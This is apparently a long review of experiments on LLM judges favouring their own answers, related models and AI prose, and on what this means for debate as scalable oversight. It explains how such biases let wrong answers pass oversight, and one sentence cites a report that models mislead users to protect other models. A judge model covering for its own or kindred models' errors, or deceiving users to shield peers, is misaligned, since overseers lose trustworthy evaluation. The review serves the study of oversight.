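The judge picks its own answer 80 times out of 100, 30 points above an even split. Its answers also deserved to win 80 times, so the bias disappears once quality is subtracted, with the ten errors in its own favour balancing the ten against it. The second row still looks bad, because the judge chose its own wrong answer half the time when only the rival was right.

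*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. It estimates answer quality with a "gold judgment", the combined verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. A judge's DBG score is the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judgment gives them. On 500 everyday requests from the AlpacaEval test set, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. Under the gold judgment, Qwen's answers won 54.5% of the time. Qwen therefore had a DBG score of −2.2 points, even though it chose its own answers more often than Llama did. With 500 requests, chance alone can move a win rate by that much, so the result shows no clear bias in either direction.

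The DBG score is based on the assumption that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + *b*), where δ is the quality gap between the answers, *b* is the judge's bias, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The same bias therefore produces different scores depending on the quality gap. A bias of *b* = 0.5 raises the probability by about 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good (σ(0.5) − σ(0)), but by less than 2 when the judge's own answer is far better (σ(3.5) − σ(3)). A small DBG score is therefore weak evidence of impartiality when the judge's own answers are nearly always much better.

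The gold judgments are only approximate. In a check on 100 requests, one model's win rate was 66% according to the gold judgments and 63% according to human annotators, but the two sets of judgments agreed on only 74% of individual cases. The gold judges are also AI models, so they could make the same mistakes as the judges being tested.

### Holding on to a wrong answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, and programming tasks (MBPP+) checked by running the code. Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

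They calculated two rates from the questions on which exactly one answer was right:

- The legitimate share is the number of times the judge picked its own answer and was right, divided by all the times it picked its own answer. In the example it is 70/80, or 87.5%.
- The harmful rate is the number of times the judge picked its own wrong answer, divided by all the times only the opponent was right. In the example it is 10/20, or 50%.

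On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. It rarely got a problem wrong that an opponent got right, but when it did, it usually favoured its own answer.

How often Qwen2.5-72B kept its wrong answers depended on the opponent. On MMLU, it did so in every case where the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B was right, but in only 21% of cases where GPT-4o was right. A fixed preference for its own text would not produce such a gap. The judge may have responded to how well the opponent explained its answer, or GPT-4o may have been right on different questions from Llama-3.2-1B.

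A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. To separate this from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, kept the question and the better answer but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. They measured self-preference as the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer minus the probability that it votes for the other model's. If the judge in the example chose its own wrong answers on 10 of the 20 problems and another model's on 9, only 5 of the 50 percentage points would be self-preference.

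They reran four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the substitution accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods, and 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was typically small, but a few judges still showed a large one. On MMLU, for example, Llama-3.3-70B was still 23 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's.

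Later evidence leaves little support for the 2024 result, even on the news summary task that produced it. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had written the worse of two summaries, they were about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose it than they were to choose an equally inferior summary by another model. These figures are not conclusive, because each rests on only 59 to 173 summaries and GPT-5 decided which summary was worse.

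Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to uncertainty in the judge, but it is still harmful because it lets wrong answers win. Their matching also requires only that both answers be wrong, so the other model may have made the same mistake as the judge. If the judge votes for both answers because it believes the mistake, the subtraction removes those votes from the measure. That is correct for studying whether a judge favours its own text, but a developer using the judge to train a similar model would still want to count them.

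### Measuring without an answer key

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against others that counted as equal, with each pair shown in both orders.

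Their measure is β = ρ − ρ₀, where ρ is how often the judge picks its own answer in both orders of presentation, and ρ₀ is how often it picks a designated answer in both orders when neither answer is its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest β, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so it chose its own answers much less often than the baseline. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

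A judge can also have a β of zero because it cannot tell which answer is better. For Llama-3.2-3B, both rates were 0.007, because it almost never gave the same verdict when the answers were swapped. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested each judge on pairs with a large quality gap, and Llama-3.2-3B found the better answer only 51% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking did hardly better. This is surprising for strong reasoning models and may reflect the instruction to reply with a single letter.

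The standard for calling two answers equal is rough. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the gap that counted as equal, although the main conclusions held when Yang and colleagues tightened or loosened the threshold. The baseline also does not remove a judge's general taste in style, though they say it does. Their formula counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so ρ₀ is half the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer after the two are swapped. A judge that likes bullet points and uses them itself will still have a positive β, even if it cannot tell which answers are its own.

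A study with newer models avoids the need for equal answers by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used 620 questions that American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the measure is

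*D* = (average rank from the seven outside judges) − (rank from its own author).

Rank 1 is best, so a positive *D* means the model that wrote the answer ranked it higher than the other judges did. All eight judges had a positive average, including some whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest, and the overall average was 1.22 places. Since every model both writes and judges, eight judges who agreed on the ranking would put their own answers in place 4.5 on average. With a bias of 1.22, they put them at about 3.4. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the effect was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

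A model cannot get a positive *D* just by writing good answers, because the outside judges rank the same answers. Ansari and colleagues' measure does not use a medically correct ranking, so it cannot show which judge was right. Differences in taste can also produce a positive *D*. If each model writes the kind of answer it rates highly, all eight will favour their own answers without recognising them.

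### Recognition, familiar wording and shared mistakes

Self-recognition is the most worrying explanation from the standpoint of oversight, since a judge that can recognise its own text could favour it deliberately. It also has the weakest evidence, mainly the 2024 training experiments and trials in which swapping the author labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of the two news datasets. The label trials are limited evidence because a model can respond to a label without being able to recognise its own prose.

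Familiar wording would have a similar effect without recognition. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is on that basis:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per word).

If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it generated words to which it assigned high probabilities. Wataoka and colleagues, whose work Ansari and colleagues summarise, found that LLM judges rated low-perplexity answers higher than human evaluators did. *Who Judges Matters (2026)* runs a similar test on judges and related models by recording how probable each answer is to the judge.

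Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the role of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. They removed DeepSeek from the gold judges for this test. The DBG score of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4. When they trained two different models on the same data, both showed less self-preference. They also found that judges gave more attention to their own answers, where attention means the weights that control how much each part of a text influences a model's output.

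These results suggest that wording accounts for a good part of the effect. But rewriting an answer removes both the familiar phrases and the cues a judge could use to recognise its own work, so the test cannot separate familiarity from recognition. Greater attention to a text could also occur under either explanation.

The third explanation is shared mistakes, where a judge accepts a wrong answer because of the same gap in knowledge that produced it. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models which solved more tasks also judged them better, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. The substitution experiment tests this explanation more directly, because it changes who wrote the answer while the judge's gap in knowledge stays the same. Roytburg and colleagues also measured the judge's uncertainty by how evenly it split its probability between the two answers. The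 uncertainty was similar whether the wrong answer was the judge's own or another model's (a correlation of 0.85).

Difficulty with the question is therefore the best-supported cause of the large effects in the early studies. It does not explain the remaining tenth, and it could reflect either a shared false belief or plain guessing. Comparing wrong answers that repeat the judge's mistake with those that make a different one would help to separate these two possibilities.

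### Larger judges and judges that reason

Studies disagree about whether self-preference grows with capability, largely because they subtract different baselines when measuring it. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that self-preference shrinks. They had Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judge their own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's. The DBG score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to 2.1 for the model with 14 billion.

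Much of that fall probably reflects better judging. A very small model's answers are rarely better than a large model's, but a small judge choosing at random would still pick its own half the time. If its answers were better 8% of the time, random choice alone would give a DBG score of 42. Roytburg and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. On AlpacaEval, the smallest Qwen2.5 model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, and for other models' inferior answers just as often.

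The trend reverses when judging ability is taken into account. The results below are for Qwen2.5 on MMLU questions that the judge had answered wrongly.

| Judge's parameters | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over votes for another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
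| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

Larger models make fewer mistakes, so the last row is based on only 50 questions, compared with 173 for the first. Not all model families show the trend. On MATH500, the four Llama judges, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, all voted for their own wrong answers slightly less often than for other models'. Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias.

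The most plausible reading is that stronger judges make fewer errors but, in some model families, favour their own wrong answers more strongly. A stronger judge's average bias may therefore look small on a test of mostly easy questions. That average is least informative about hard questions, which are the ones scalable oversight needs the judge for.

Chen, Wei and colleagues let judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and also tested models trained to reason at length. On MATH500, the harmful rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge fell from 71% to 56% with ordinary reasoning, and a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 reached 35%. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks, the corresponding figures were 65%, 21% and 13%. The gains on MMLU were smaller. The reasoning-trained models judged their own answers, not those of the original models, so their lower rates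 may partly reflect a different set of mistakes.

Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results when they combined reasoning with their substitution. Some judges showed less self-preference, but Qwen models tended to show more, and so did judges on MMLU overall. Reasoning can lower the harmful rate without reducing self-preference, because it helps a judge notice other models' wrong answers as well as its own.

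Chen, Wang and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from reasoning. A reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B had a DBG score of 4.8 points, against 2.6 for the ordinary assistant version. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scored only 0.6, but its answers deserved to win 92.4% of the time, which left little room for a higher score. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning slightly raised the bias of some judges. They also report self-preference between 0.336 and 0.540 for a Qwen3 reasoning model on the three main task types. Those tasks made up 86% of the requests, so these figures are hard to reconcile with the model's overall score of 0.124.

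### Answers without arguments

In all of these experiments, the judge reads finished answers and decides alone, with nobody to point out errors in the answer it favours. If an opponent identified the faulty step, Qwen2.5-72B might stop keeping its wrong answers on MATH500, or it might dismiss the objection because it still accepted that step as correct. The experiments don't show which would happen, and this is the most important question for debate.

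These experiments also compare the judge's text with text from other models. When both debaters are copies of the judge, a general self-preference cancels out, but a preference for familiar wording could still favour the more predictable argument. A measure based only on who wrote the text would not detect this.

The answers were also ordinary ones, since no model had learned to write for the judge that would grade it. A judge's average bias may be much smaller on ordinary answers than on the answers that training selects, just as Irving distinguishes ordinary questions from those that debaters steer towards.

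## Experiments on whether AI judges favour related models and other AIs

In training, a judge usually grades a related model's answers instead of its own, and that model may have learned from text the judge wrote. Experimenters have found that judges favour related models too, although some of this favouritism is just agreement between models that share the same false beliefs.

### Students of the judge

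Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate the answers of a large one, the teacher. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) tested whether teachers overrate their own students. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers. They used versions of the small models that had only learned to predict text, so that no other teacher had already influenced them. The teachers then judged the students against each other on 1,305 questions from two public tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

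The preference leakage score compares how two teachers judge the same pair of students. Each student has a win rate from its own teacher, *W*₁, and a win rate from the other teacher, *W*₂. The researchers calculate

(*W*₁ − *A*) / *A*, where *A* = (*W*₁ + *W*₂) / 2,

and average the result over the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, then *A* is 50% and the score is 20%. Two teachers who agreed would score zero.

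With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students gave a similar pattern (27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%). Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every pair with a large score includes Gemini. The score only measures how far two judges disagree, so a large score could mean that each judge favours its own student, or that one judge has unusual preferences and its student learned them.

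The researchers then varied how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the student's training data, but only for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students.

| Judge's relation to the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, and answered the same prompts again | 19.3% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, and answered new prompts | 22.3% |
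| Same series (for example, GPT-4 Turbo judging for GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Older series from the same developer (for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Favouritism depended far more on whether a model's training data traced back to the judge than on whether the two shared a developer. In the second and third rows, the new student could pick up the judge's habits only through an earlier student, and most of the effect remained. The last row is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also weaker judges, and partly random decisions pull the score towards zero.

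The effect also grew with the share of the student's training data that came from the teacher, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. This makes it hard to choose an unrelated judge, because most developers do not disclose their models' training data.

The score depended heavily on how the student learned. It fell from 23.6% with imitation to 5.2% when the teacher only chose between two of the student's answers and the student trained on those choices. Training on choices is closer to RLAIF than imitation is, so the 23.6% figure probably overstates what a judge's choices alone would pass on in one round of training. With no training and four of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt, the score was −2.7%.

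The teachers could not reliably recognise their students. When asked whether a single answer came from its student, each teacher was right between 41% and 53% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. But a small classifier (BERT), trained to tell which of three students had written an answer, was right 82.4% of the time. The text therefore contained cues to its source, and the judges may have responded to them without being able to identify the source.

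Style seems to account for a large part of the bias towards related models. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 as a judge because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. For the pair of GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed the original style, and to 9.8% when it removed the formatting. For Llama and Gemini, it fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either change. Mathematical questions showed the least bias, presumably because a definite answer leaves less room for taste.

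### Judges that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can also resemble each other, if they get the same things wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this resemblance as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 49% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 3% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, then κ = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Two models that pick different wrong options on the same question count as disagreeing. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of just its top choice.

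Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro test. The models wrote free-form answers, and the judges decided whether each was correct without an answer key. The researchers also gave the models the same questions as multiple choice to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The two formats are not quite comparable, but the judge seems to have overrated both models, and Qwen2.5-7B considerably more.

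Across all the models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Squaring these figures suggests that similarity accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy does not explain.

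Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge with no such preference could produce the same result, because without an answer key it will give credit for mistakes it shares. Models that make similar mistakes may also write alike, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of shared mistakes from that of similar writing. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. To show causation, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that.

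More capable models also seem to be more similar to each other. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after the correction for chance. These were openly available models from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may differ. If the trend has continued, using a judge from another company provides less independence than one might expect.

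A model may also learn less from a judge that is similar to it. In another experiment, the researchers trained the stronger model in each of 12 pairs on the weaker model's labels, across 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

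### Telling the judge whose work it is

In these experiments, the judge saw only the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did roughly the opposite in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removing the prose and adding a label. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. No model wrote a story, so there was no writing style to recognise. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

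Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored. They also excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. The remaining eight favoured their own selections by an average of 0.003 points, compared with 0.18 for all ten. Individual judges still varied a good deal, so an average near zero does not show that each one was unbiased.

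In the second experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections from another model that the judge had scored almost equally. They then told the judge, truthfully or falsely, that each selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. The label changed the score by an estimated 0.43 points, and the true source changed it by only 0.02.

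Six of the ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease, of 0.34 points. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The label seems to change what the judge expects to find, since a fixed bonus alone would have raised all three scores.

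These labels only distinguish the judge's work from everyone else's, so they don't show how a judge would treat "a model from your own developer". Real names also bring in reputation. Chae and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Saraf and colleagues, which found that the name Claude raised scores from three commercial judges. The name Gemini lowered them, so Gemini appeared to be biased against itself.

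### AI prose against human prose

Although the label "another language model" usually lowered a text's score somewhat, AI text does very well against human text. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (*AI–AI bias*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) asked five models to recommend one of two products, scientific papers or films from their descriptions. Both descriptions were of the same item, but one was written by a person and the other by a language model. The judges saw every pair in both orders, without author labels. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human advertisement to a list of features, and the models wrote new descriptions from that list, so both versions contained much the same facts.

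AI judges might choose AI text because it is better, so the researchers also asked people to choose. They reasoned that better text should sway people too, so they counted as bias only the amount by which the AI judges' rate of choosing AI text exceeded the human rate.

| Item | Writer of the AI text | People who chose the AI text | Models that chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
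| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The 53-point gap for products is hard to dismiss, but the human comparison rests on only 13 research assistants, with six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. For the films, the models had only a title and a year to write from, so the summaries may also have differed in content. GPT-4 chose whichever film came first 73% of the time, and this position bias would hide part of any preference for AI text. In the paper's example, a judge that picks the first item 80% of the time and the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases would appear to prefer AI text only 58% of the time.

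*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used a larger sample of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Language models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each judge then saw two unlabelled summaries of the same candidate, one written by a human and one by the judge itself, and picked the stronger one.

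The paper measures bias as the probability that the judge picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. In the June 2026 revision, this difference ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points for the five larger judges. GPT-4o had the highest figure, which means it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. These figures are adjusted for length, tone, grammar and how well the summary matches the résumé. Smaller models showed less bias (28 points for Mistral-7B), and the smallest showed none.

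Such adjustments account for quality only crudely, since a summary can have the right length and tone and still be bad. Xu and colleagues therefore had 18 people compare some of the summaries, three for each pair of writers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own summaries even where the people thought the human-written one was better.

The preference was much weaker when another AI had written the alternative. With the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over Llama's by 15.5 points and over GPT-4o's by 12. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference either way. None of these differences was statistically significant when Xu and colleagues used the human verdicts as the standard instead. They compared human writing only with the judge's own text, so much of what they call self-preference may be a preference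 for AI prose in general, as in the product descriptions.

The study also simulated shortlisting. The judge chose four résumés from a pool of ten, which included two from each of five candidates. One had a summary written by a human and the other had a summary written by the judge. Across 24 occupations, with 30 runs each, the résumés with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama.

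Hiring is very different from debate, but the comparison between human and AI prose matters wherever people take part in oversight. If a person writes an objection to a model's answer and an AI judge decides between the two, the person may start at a disadvantage.

### Style, belief, name and concern

A judge that favours a related model may be responding to the text's style, a belief the two models share, the related model's name, or its interests. Bias towards a name is the easiest to prevent, because developers can remove the name. Bias towards a style is harder to prevent, because rewriting the text removed, at best, only about half of the preference for student models. Rewriting doesn't help when the judge and the related model share a false belief, because a faithful rewrite keeps the false claim.

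*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that AI models can mislead their users to protect one another without being told to. None of the judging experiments tests whether a judge favours another model in order to protect it.

### When favour cancels out

Whether a judge's preference for related models changes the outcome depends on whether the other debater benefits from it too. As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge backs the truthful side with log-odds of 0.85, or a 70% chance, and adds 0.5 for any debater related to it. Log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), are used here so that the bias can simply be added.

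| Debaters related to the judge | Log-odds for the truthful side | Chance that the truthful side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.85 | 70% |
| Only the truthful one | 1.35 | 79% |
| Only the false one | 0.35 | 59% |
| Both | 0.85 | 70% |

With two relatives, as when one model plays both sides, the bonuses cancel out and the judge is as accurate as before.

When only one debater is related to the judge, an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the bias. If the relative argues for the truth half the time, the judge is right in 69% of debates, only one percentage point less than an unbiased judge. But the relative wins 60% of the debates, although both models argue for the truth equally often. A developer who used these debates to decide which model to trust would choose the relative because of the judge's bias.

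A bonus of 0.5 lies between the sizes Xu and colleagues measured. DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own summaries over GPT-4o's corresponds to about 0.24, while GPT-4o's preference for its own summaries over human ones corresponds to about 2.3. If a bonus of 2.3 carried over to debate, a truthful person arguing against a model related to the judge would win only 19% of the time. However, a preference among résumé summaries probably doesn't carry over in full to arguments about facts.

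When a judge grades one answer alone, no opponent receives the same bonus to cancel it out. If the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers from an unrelated model, a bonus of 0.5 in log-odds means it accepts 41% from a related one. This matters most when acceptance has direct consequences, such as when a checker decides whether a company may use a piece of research. It matters less in training if every answer comes from the same model and gets the same bonus, because training mainly compares those answers with each other. But a bonus for style varies between answers, so training would still reward the model for sounding like the judge.

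A false belief shared by the judge and the debaters can bias the result even when both debaters are copies of one model, because it favours a claim rather than a particular debater. Suppose two copies debate whether a combination of drugs is dangerous. The combination is dangerous, but the judge, a model from the same family, believes it is safe. If that belief lowers the truthful side's log-odds of winning by 1.5, that side's chance of winning falls from 70% to 34%, and it stays at 34% if the copies swap sides.

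The debaters probably share the judge's false belief, since they learned from much the same data. The copy assigned to argue that the drugs are dangerous may then not know the fact that would change the judge's mind. If the debaters may choose their own answers, both may say that the combination is safe, so that nobody argues for the truth. A debater from another model family might know that the combination is dangerous, but the trend that Goel and colleagues found suggests that this becomes less likely as models improve.

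## Debate experiments with AI and human judges

An AI judge that compares two finished answers has to find the mistakes by itself. Debate adds an opponent whose role is to point them out. To test whether this helps, researchers have run debates between ordinary models and, where possible, checked the judges' verdicts against known answers. None of these debaters had been trained against the judge it faced.

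Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that in 2022 short debates failed to help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got better results by letting the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. The same year, Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics and coding. On those tasks, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered without it, and debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

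In experiments with a hidden text, a debater can give the judge missing information by quoting a line. A judge who holds a false belief or prefers long answers already has the evidence but weighs it badly, so experiments without a hidden text more closely resemble the problem of bias.

### A critic who knows better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works if the judge can see everything. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, using the same model, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

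The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that accepts everything. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is 80% accurate without having caught a single mistake. For the correct solutions,

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*),

where *a* is the number of correct solutions accepted, *b* the number of wrong ones accepted and *c* the number of correct ones rejected. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for the wrong solutions. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.89 for the correct solutions and 0 for the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

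The last two columns below show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, in the transcripts the researchers reviewed.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
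| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and judges who saw the critique scored within three points of the critic. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critique instead of checking it. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairings, the experiment cannot show which one mattered. Elasky and colleagues treat the rule as a hypothesis, which seems right with only five pairings.

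Debate did correct one kind of bias here, a general lean towards yes or no. Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash accepted solutions too readily. Seeing the critic's opening statement reduced their acceptance of wrong solutions by 35 and 20.5 percentage points, respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 leaned the other way and rejected many correct solutions. The opening statement raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33.3 points, but also raised its acceptance of wrong ones by 8.5. The statement moved each judge towards the critic's verdict, which helped because the critic was right more often.

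Nearly all the gain came from that first critique. Adding rebuttals changed 1% to 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings and did not measurably improve the score. Adding a second consultant that defended its own solution, instead of a critic, made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points.

Warning the judge about bias backfired. The original instructions told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. When the researchers removed these warnings, Qwen3.5-35B's consultancy score rose by about eight points, which cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 7.3. In some debates where both sides correctly said that a program worked, the judge had followed the warnings by inventing a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and overruled both sides.

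The critics' mistakes were mostly failures to object, as would happen if they shared a false belief with the proposer. A judge that follows the critic may then accept a wrong solution with more confidence than before.

### Allowing the debaters to change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried to reduce how much the judge has to decide. They used expert-level questions that two models had answered differently, with at least one answer correct. In ordinary debate, where each model defended its first answer to the end, weaker AI judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking between the two answers at random.

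In the alternative protocol, the models work together. At each turn, they look for the premise or step on which they disagree (the crux), and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop if they agree. Judges were right 62.1% of the time under this protocol.

If the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, its accuracy is roughly

P(both models end on the truth) + P(they still disagree) × *q*,

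where *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right side in a remaining dispute. Suppose the models agree on the truth in 50% of cases, agree on a falsehood in 20% and stay divided in 30%. A judge who can only guess (*q* = ½) would still be right 65% of the time. In ordinary debate the models never agree, so the same judge would be right 50% of the time.

A biased judge can do less damage under this arrangement, but only because the models make most of the decision, so correlated errors between the models can do more. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, but even honest models could agree on a falsehood if they make the same mistake, and the judge would then approve it.

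### People who already have an opinion

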